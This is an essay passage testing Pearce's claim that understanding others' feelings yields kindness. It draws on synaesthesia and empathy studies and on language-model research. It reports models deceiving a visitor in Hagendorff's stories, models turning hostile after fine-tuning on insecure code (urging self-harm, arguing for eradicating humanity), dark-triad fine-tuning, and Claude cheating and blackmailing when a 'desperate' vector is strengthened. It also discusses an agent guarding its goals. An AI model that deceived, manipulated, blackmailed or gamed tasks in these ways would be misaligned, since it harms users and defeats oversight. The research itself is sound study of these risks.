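The synaesthetes showed only one statistically reliable difference in each study: they scored higher in emotional reactivity in 2007 and lower in social skills in 2016. Baron-Cohen and colleagues also gave some of the participants tests with right and wrong answers. The synaesthetes were no better than others at recognising emotions in photographs of faces, or at judging what people were thinking or feeling from their eyes alone.

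The larger study deserves more weight. With three subscales, chance alone would produce at least one "significant" difference about 14% of the time if the scales were independent, so the 2007 result could easily be a fluke. But the comparison groups scored much the same in both studies, while the synaesthetes' scores differed greatly between them, perhaps partly because the researchers chose the synaesthetes differently. Banissy and Ward confirmed the condition with the tapping experiment. Baron-Cohen and colleagues relied mainly on people's own reports of feeling touch when they saw it, and may have included some people with a different condition.

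Neither study observed how synaesthetes treat other people, so neither directly tests Pearce's claim about unfriendliness. But similar experiences are common enough to give some reason to doubt it. *Why vicarious experience is not an instance of synesthesia* cites estimates that 1.6% of people feel touch when they see it, and that about 30% feel pain when they see someone else's. If such feelings made cruelty impossible, nearly a third of people would be incapable of it, and this would probably already be known. However, most of these people may feel only a twinge, whereas Pearce imagines a mind that feels every pain as sharply as the person who has it.

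The tapping experiment also raises a doubt about the second step, because the synaesthetes' extra sensations led them to make more mistakes about who had been touched. *Visual perspective and body ownership modulate vicarious pain and touch* suggests that mirror-touch synaesthesia may come from overactive touch regions in the brain, a poor ability to distinguish between oneself and others, or both. If the second explanation is right, a mirror-touch synaesthete partly mistakes other people's experiences for their own, whereas an adequate representation of someone's pain should include whose pain it is.

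### Helping or leaving

Even when one person does feel another's pain, helping is only one way to stop feeling it. The observer could also leave the room.

The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested this in 1981. Students watched a woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Some had been told that Elaine's values and interests were like theirs, which was meant to make them feel more concern for her. Others had been told that she was very different. If they didn't help, half of each group could leave after two of the ten rounds, while the rest would have to watch all ten.

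Among the students who thought Elaine was different from them, 64% offered to take her place when they would otherwise have to keep watching, but only 18% did when they could leave. Among those who thought she was like them, the figures were 82% and 91%. Each percentage comes from only eleven students, but the contrast is large. The students who thought Elaine was different seem to have wanted mainly to end their own discomfort, while those who thought she was like them seem to have wanted her shocks to stop.

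This is the difference between affective empathy and empathic concern. Lamm (2019) similarly distinguishes "feeling as" another person from "feeling for" them, and says that mainly the second leads people to help. Lamm also associates vicarious distress, in which another's suffering upsets the observer, with a weak distinction between self and other. One explanation of mirror-touch synaesthesia is similar, so the mirror-touch synaesthete, Pearce's model of a benevolent mind, may resemble the students who left.

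A full-spectrum mind could not escape other people's suffering by leaving the room, because Pearce supposes that it understands every point of view wherever it is. But it could modify itself to dull its empathy. Elsewhere in the chapter, Pearce describes a similar fix, in which someone adds a gene that improves learning, finds that it also makes pain worse, and adds a second gene to dull the pain. To rule out such a change, Pearce must assume that the mind wants to go on understanding others even when it hurts, which means it already cares about something besides its own comfort.

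### Why "autistic" is the wrong word

Pearce applies the word "autistic" to machines as well as to IQ tests. In the 2012 chapter he calls his imaginary unfeeling robot a "Hyper-Autist", and his talk slides include the phrase "autistic AI". In the 2013 exchange he said that anyone who met an agent devoted to making paperclips would think of autism.

Research that distinguishes kinds of empathy doesn't support this usage. Researchers have linked autism with difficulty in cognitive empathy, or working out what others feel, which is different from being unmoved by their suffering. *Vicarious ratings of social touch* cites some evidence that autistic people's empathy for pain is intact. It also describes the "double empathy problem", the hypothesis that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble reading *each other*. Psychopathy is closer to the reverse pattern, since psychopathic people can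 often work out what others feel but respond to it less.

The study by Baron-Cohen and colleagues provides a more direct counterexample to Pearce, who treats the "Hyper-Autist" and the mirror-touch synaesthete as opposites. Of the 135 people who reported mirror-touch synaesthesia and passed the medical screening, 41 (30%) also reported an autism diagnosis. The true proportion may be much lower, because the researchers recruited partly through a website for autism research, but these people still reported both conditions.

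### From feeling to impartial concern

Pearce's argument also requires that feeling a pain always comes with a motive to end it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, disputed this in the 2013 exchange. He thought happiness seems desirable in itself only because of how the human brain represents its own motives. He argued that a mind built differently could know all about those motives without sharing them.

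Pearce answered with the example of heroin, which he had heard produces bliss without desire. He added that pleasure and wanting depend on different systems in the brain, so blocking one system and stimulating the other should produce pleasure without wanting, or wanting without pleasure. This is a good reply to the suggestion that happiness is just a kind of motive, but it also weakens his third step. If bliss can occur without any urge to seek more of it, agony might occur without any urge to stop it, and Pearce would need to explain why pain is different.

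A mind might also contain pain that doesn't affect its decisions. Another commenter suggested that a machine simulating a suffering person in enough detail would contain real suffering, but that this need not affect what the machine did. Pearce can reply that, on his account of binding, a pain sealed off in a simulation isn't part of the machine's own unified experience, so the machine as a whole doesn't feel it. Still, a pain can be fully part of someone's experience without determining what they do, as when marathon runners feel their legs hurting and keep running.

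In defending the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom argues that even if some beliefs can motivate an agent by themselves, the agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. Pearce similarly concedes in another online discussion that a greater ability to take others' perspectives is not guaranteed to lead to matching action. His example is that people have become more concerned about farm animals, but factory farming has continued to grow.

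Pearce relies on impartiality to connect understanding others' feelings with being kind. He regards each person's sense of being at the centre of the world as an illusion that evolved because it helped our ancestors reproduce. He thinks a mind that saw through this illusion would count everyone's pain equally.

An agent can know that it isn't the centre of the world and still care more about itself. A mother who knows that her daughter matters no more than other children may still save her first. Bostrom discusses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. He knows the agony will hurt, and when Tuesday comes he will mind it as much as anyone. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no side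 on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning.

If Parfit's man is irrational, an agent that ignores a pain because it is somebody else's may be irrational too, and Pearce would say it is. That is a claim about what agents have reason to care about, and many philosophers would defend it. But it doesn't follow from an accurate representation of pain, because Parfit's man doesn't misrepresent anything.

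Understanding every point of view includes understanding cruel ones. If fully understanding a desire means sharing it, a mind that understood a torturer would want to torture. Pearce can answer that an impartial mind would weigh the torturer's pleasure against the victim's agony and side with the victim. He also warns that if people today could read one another's thoughts, most relationships would collapse in acrimony because so many of those thoughts are ill-natured. In both cases, the kindness that was supposed to come from understanding comes from impartiality instead.

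### Capable agents that feel nothing

Most defenders of the orthogonality thesis could accept Pearce's conclusion about full-spectrum minds and still worry about agents without such minds. In the 2013 exchange, Yudkowsky described one that accurately predicts the results of its actions and always picks the action it expects to produce the most paperclips. It could know exactly how much people want to be happy and use that knowledge to manipulate them, without feeling any pleasure or pain itself.

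Pearce objected that an agent which discovered agony would have learned something momentous about the world and could hardly leave its goals unchanged. Yudkowsky replied that the agent would have nothing left to discover, since it could already predict everything that people in agony do and say. He added that if understanding happiness requires being moved by it, as Pearce holds, then nobody can understand a conscious paperclip-maker without feeling compelled to make paperclips. Pearce doubted that a mind could value paperclips like that, because he didn't see how anything could matter to a mind without pleasure or pain.

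Bostrom argues that an agent usually has reason to protect its present goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. So even if Pearce is right that feeling agony would change the machine's goals, a paperclip-maker that expected to lose interest in paperclips once it could feel pain would have a reason never to acquire that ability. It could remain ignorant, in Pearce's sense, in order to keep making paperclips.

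Stuart Armstrong gives the fullest defence of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He admits that it is false if taken literally, because an agent that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. He excludes such goals, and goals too complicated for an agent to use, and argues that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any other goal. He defines intelligence as efficiency at achieving goals, and thinks that on this definition it sounds ridiculous to expect all very efficient programs to end up with the same goal. He repeats an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

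Armstrong also describes what would have to be true if the orthogonality thesis were false. There would have to be some goal that no society could build an efficient machine to pursue, even if it badly wanted to and had a million years and enormous resources. It would also have to be impossible to build an "oracle", a superintelligent machine that answers questions accurately. If an oracle existed, a much less capable machine with the goal of making paperclips could use it to find which of its options would produce the most, then act on the answer. Together, the two machines would behave like a superintelligent paperclip-maker.

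Pearce could reply that Armstrong's argument needs an oracle that predicts people well but doesn't care about them, because one that felt everyone's pain might refuse to answer. In 2012 Pearce doubted that an unfeeling machine could predict people well enough. The dispute is then about what machines can do without feelings, and the motivation claim no longer helps to settle it. In his reply to Worley, Gómez-Emilsson granted that a machine without feelings could take over the world.

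Pearce has made much the same concession. In the discussion where he mentioned factory farming, he separated two cases. For biological minds that feel pleasure and pain, he thought there was a strong case that rational agents would come to phase out suffering. He said he struggled with the idea that an unfeeling paperclip-maker could be superintelligent, but agreed that if such a machine is feasible and even probable, the orthogonality thesis is most likely true. He has since admitted that zombie AI outperforms humans in most cognitive domains, which makes that condition much harder for him to reject.

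## What language models show about understanding without kindness

Pearce's motivation claim is about beings that feel what others feel. If language models feel nothing, as he believes, their conduct isn't evidence for or against it. But their conduct can be used to test a weaker claim, that skill alone at working out what others think and feel makes an agent kind. Pearce doesn't hold this view, since he thinks partial understanding also makes better torturers. Still, no other version of the motivation claim could reassure anyone about a machine without feelings.

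If models do feel something, the evidence bears more directly on Pearce's thesis. He wrote on HedWeb in 2025 that if digital computers could support minds with pleasure and pain, the orthogonality thesis would be in doubt, because he would expect such minds to widen their moral concern as humans have. Yudkowsky replied that a machine could know exactly how compelling pain is to a person without being moved by it, since "Their qualia are not hooked up to your qualia." Pearce answered that his own qualia aren't hooked up to anyone else's either. He said he behaves well because he knows he has no special place in the world, and he asked why a superintelligence would be different.

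On that view, a model that had feelings and still urged people to hurt themselves would be some evidence against Pearce's thesis. It would not be decisive, because he was describing a superintelligence with access to every point of view, and a model might have feelings of its own without sharing a user's. A true counterexample would have to feel the user's distress and be cruel anyway, and nobody knows how to check whether a model feels a user's distress.

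### Misleading a burglar

*Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) includes a story in which you are in a house with someone who wants to see a very expensive item. Only you know which room it is in, and you point to the wrong one. The task is to predict where the other person will look. GPT-4 and ChatGPT each answered correctly 99% of the time.

Hagendorff then made the visitor a burglar, told the model that it didn't want the item stolen, and asked which room it would point out. GPT-4 sent the burglar to the wrong room in 98% of cases and ChatGPT in 90%. In a harder version, the burglar expects a trick, so telling the truth protects the item. GPT-4 told the truth only 12% of the time, or 70% when Hagendorff told it to think step by step about what everyone believed.

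These results show that a model can use its understanding of false beliefs, but they provide little evidence about its motives, partly because misleading a burglar is hardly unkind. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) also points out that the stories state who knows what and give the model a goal that requires deception.

Another of Hagendorff's experiments is more useful here. He removed the burglar from the story, so the visitor only wants to look at the item and there is no reason to mislead anyone. Half of the time, he first asked the model to imagine that its wealth was at stake and to describe how it might outmanoeuvre its rivals, even unethically. He used a second story in which you can mislead the visitor by sticking a label on the wrong box. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers.

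| Model | Story | Without the passage about rivals | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Rooms | 9 | 53 |
| ChatGPT | Labels | 36 | 49 |
| GPT-4 | Rooms | 0.4 | 60 |
| GPT-4 | Labels | 23 | 91 |

The added passage contained no information about what visitors believe, so GPT-4 presumably understood the visitor equally well with or without it. Yet in the story about the rooms, GPT-4 went from almost never deceiving the visitor to doing so more than half the time when the passage was added, so its understanding did not prevent the deception.

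One could object that the passage invited GPT-4 to play a part, and playing Iago doesn't make an actor cruel. Hagendorff also had to disguise some of his instructions to stop the models from refusing. A better test of the weaker claim would use a model that turns hostile in response to ordinary questions.

### From insecure code to hostile advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported such a case in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The answers did not mention the flaws, and no example was about hurting anyone.

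Afterwards, the model gave hostile answers on subjects unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for eradicating humanity. About 20% of its answers to eight questions the researchers selected were of this kind, compared with almost none from the original GPT-4o.

Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that users in the examples had requested for a computer security class. So the insecure code alone was not responsible. The model seems to have learned what sort of assistant would insert a security flaw into a user's program without telling them, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

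*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), provides more evidence for this explanation. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects produced the same effect, while fine-tuning it on good advice about those subjects did not. When asked for ten ways to make money fast, the model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

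Wang and colleagues then used a tool that splits a model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. One component, which they named the "toxic persona", was normally most active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o hostile, and weakening it made the hostile models behave better. Fine-tuning on just over a hundred examples of good code also removed nearly all the hostility.

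In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such components in a million web documents of the kind models train on. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single component could make as many as 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned.

Skill at reading minds doesn't make a model kind, perhaps because a model learns to predict both con men and nurses from its training text. It could use the same understanding of people for every character, though only some of those characters are kind. If so, fine-tuning would change which character the model plays without changing how well it understands people.

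However, the effect is less dependable than the early reports suggested. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), it is sensitive to minor properties of the training examples. Differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran the largest comparison, fine-tuning eight open models on thirteen sets of examples. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after, using only questions outside the subject of the training. Their score is the share of the possible worsening that actually happened:

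(rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

For example, a model that misbehaved in 20% of its answers before training and 60% afterwards would score 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Training on insecure code, the original recipe, produced an average of zero misaligned answers to the original eight questions across these models, but it made them more discriminatory in other tests.

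The two newest models were the most resistant, but this is weak evidence that more capable models are harder to corrupt. Susceptibility had no clear relationship with size, and the training method may have barely affected the parts of Qwen3.8-27B that matter, because its design is unusual.

The variation matters to anyone who wants to know how often fine-tuning goes wrong. It matters less for the weaker claim that understanding people isn't enough to make an agent kind, because a single hostile model that understands people well would support that claim, and some evidently exist. Testing whether understanding *tends* to make agents kinder would require comparing many models' skill at reading minds with how they treat people.

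### Whether hostile models still understand people

A hostile model is a counterexample to Pearce's thesis only if it still understands people. Fine-tuning might have damaged that ability, and defenders of the thesis could then say that the model became cruel because it stopped understanding people. Researchers could check this by giving a model false-belief tests before and after the training that makes it hostile. No one appears to have published that experiment, so the evidence is indirect.

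Fine-tuning can leave a model's general knowledge intact, although none of the tests described here measures theory of mind. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models trained to act as a malicious character did almost exactly as well as before on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, while models trained on incorrect advice did worse. Six of the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested stayed within two percentage points of their earlier scores on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. Ministral, the most susceptible, lost nearly seven points.

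The closest study is *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026). Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on questionnaires that measure Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, which psychologists call the "dark triad", using the highest-scoring answer to every question. The Machiavellian set had just 36 items. The researchers then gave the models other tests, including an empathy questionnaire with separate scales for recognising emotions and for enjoying other people's suffering. They also asked whether the models would approve of harmful acts whose benefits are too small to justify them under any common moral theory.

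The table shows the averages. The two empathy scales run from 1 to 5, and higher scores mean more empathy, so a low score in the third column means more pleasure in others' pain.

| Fine-tuning | Recognises emotions | Doesn't enjoy others' suffering | Approves harm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 4.64 | 22 |
| Machiavellian | 3.63 | 2.39 | 54 |
| Narcissistic | 4.16 | 3.17 | 40 |
| Psychopathic | 3.84 | 2.89 | 50 |

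This result resembles the pattern in people with psychopathic traits, but it may not show that understanding can be separated from kindness, because the models rated their own ability to recognise emotions and nobody tested it. The narcissism questionnaire that Lulla and colleagues used for training includes the statement "I can read people like a book". A model that has learned to agree with such statements will give itself a high score whether or not it has become better at reading people.

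In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) altered Llama-3.3-70B's behaviour without further training. They strengthened three components of its activity that were stronger when it played a ruthless character than when it played a kind one. On the same empathy questionnaire, its callousness score rose from 1.77 to 3.73, while its self-rated skill at recognising emotions fell only from 3.92 to 3.50. It became more willing to take credit for a team's work and to report a colleague's mistake for its own advantage, but no more willing to let a colleague take the blame or to hide a defect from a car buyer.

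Berg and Lulla also weakened the three components. The model then rated itself better at recognising emotions, at 4.42, but it approved of unjustifiable harm in 40% of cases, up from 20%. That is the opposite of what the weaker claim predicts. But the results come from five runs of one model and again depend on the model's description of itself.

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, used real tests of theory of mind. They switched off the tendency to refuse harmful requests in three small models, which then gave instructions for things like taking over somebody's computer. The models' accuracy changed by 1.4 percentage points on the questions about nested beliefs that Street had earlier helped to write, and by 0.2 points on another test of nested beliefs. Neither change was statistically significant. An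 earlier version, *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), also used questions from SimpleToM, the collection that includes Mary and the mouldy crisps, and found no significant change on those either.

This only partly fills the gap, because a model that complies with harmful requests isn't necessarily hostile. But it shows that developers' main protection against harmful behaviour can disappear while theory of mind stays about the same. This result and GPT-4's behaviour towards Hagendorff's visitor make the weaker claim look false. A false-belief test on one of Betley's or Wang's models would be easy to run and would answer the question more directly.

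### Making "you" and "Bob" more alike

Some researchers have tried to build concern for others into a model. Marc Carauleanu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, started from the idea that people who care about others represent them somewhat as they represent themselves. They gave models matched pairs of prompts, one about "you" and one about somebody else, such as Bob, and fine-tuned the models to make their internal activity for the two prompts more similar.

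The researchers used a version of Hagendorff's burglar story to test whether this made the models more honest. In the story, Bob wants to steal something and asks which room the valuable item is in. The share of deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2% in Mistral-7B, from 100% to 9.3% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, and from 100% to 2.7% in a 78-billion-parameter model. The models' general abilities declined only a little.

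The drop is large, but it is odd to call it an increase in kindness, because the honest answer helps a thief. Someone who had asked the model to look after their house would prefer the version without overlap training. The experiment shows that overlap training can reduce one kind of deception in a short story where the model has no real possessions to lose.

Alternatively, a model might name the room where the item is because it processes Bob's search as if it were its own, and that is where it would go. The mirror-touch synaesthetes made a similar mistake when they reported taps on their own faces that they had only seen on someone else's. Carauleanu and colleagues checked for this and report that the trained models could still distinguish their own knowledge from Bob's in a simple scenario. Harder false-belief tests would be more convincing.

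Overlap training comes closer than any other work on language models to a working version of Pearce's mechanism that lacks experience. It imitates the impartiality in his argument by reducing the difference between self and other. But it can only extend to others whatever concern the model has for itself. A person who treats others as they treat themselves is usually kind because they already care a lot about their own pain. If a model has no such concern, treating others more like itself gives it no reason to care about them.

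Before Carauleanu and colleagues added overlap training, these models could already follow stories about other people, but most of their answers to Bob were deceptive. Any concern for others that the training produces comes from the developers' decision to train for it, which is not how the weaker claim says kindness should arise.

### Desperation and calm in Claude

Anthropic's researchers identified 171 patterns in the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions, and found that these "emotion vectors" affect what the model does. Will, Mitch and colleagues summarise the work in the *Digital Minds Newsletter*. Strengthening the pattern for "desperate" made the model cheat on tasks and resort to blackmail more often, while strengthening "calm" made such behaviour less common. The researchers did not claim that Claude feels anything.

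A representation of an emotion can push a system towards some actions and away from others, whether or not it comes with a feeling. In this respect it works like a motive, which is part of what Pearce's mechanism requires.

The researchers strengthened a pattern that worked like the model's own desperation, and the model treated people worse. In Pearce's mechanism, empathy starts with someone else's distress and leads to an attempt to relieve it, so this result does not show empathy. If the "desperate" pattern did involve a feeling, the model would resemble the students who watched Elaine receive electric shocks and mainly wanted their own discomfort to end.

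Researchers could use the same tools to look for a functional counterpart of empathic concern. They would first find which patterns become active when a user describes being in pain, then suppress those patterns and see whether the model became less helpful to that user while remaining just as good at saying what the user felt. If it did, the model would have such a counterpart, separate from its ability to understand people. The result would also show that developers could damage the model's concern without damaging its understanding, which would weaken the hope that understanding will keep a machine kind.

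### Pearce on kind and diabolical machines

This should not surprise Pearce, who has said that machines without feelings could be kind or cruel. In 2025 he linked to an article about young people in China who find comfort in talking to DeepSeek's chatbot, and commented that zombie AI can be kinder than humans in its behaviour but also "potentially more diabolical". He predicted that well-controlled studies would find chatbots better for people's mental health than other people are. He also warned that zombie AI could design extreme suffering as readily as extreme pleasure, with no insight into what it was doing. He told Yudkowsky that he can accept the orthogonality thesis for AI without sentience.

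If Pearce is right, the kindness of today's models has to come from the people who build them. He writes that, with a sound theory of consciousness, developers could engineer unfeeling machines "reliably to detect sentience and behave benignly towards it". He has also asked whether adding a rule against killing is really beyond our collective intelligence.

Emergent misalignment is a reason to doubt the word "reliably". OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to be helpful and harmless, and further training on 6,000 examples of bad code undid part of that. A hundred or so good examples could largely repair the damage, but only if somebody noticed it.

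Detecting sentience is also a problem. When Kim and colleagues asked three models to rate how much of a mind various things have, on a scale from 0 to 10, the models gave animals an average of 4.04, while people gave them 6.25. Switching off the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests raised their average to 5.59, which suggests that safety training had lowered it, perhaps because developers want models to stop claiming to have minds. These ratings don't show how a model would treat an animal. But Pearce wants machines to help look after every sentient creature on Earth, and a machine that was gentle with everything it classed as sentient could still be terrible for the animals it left out.
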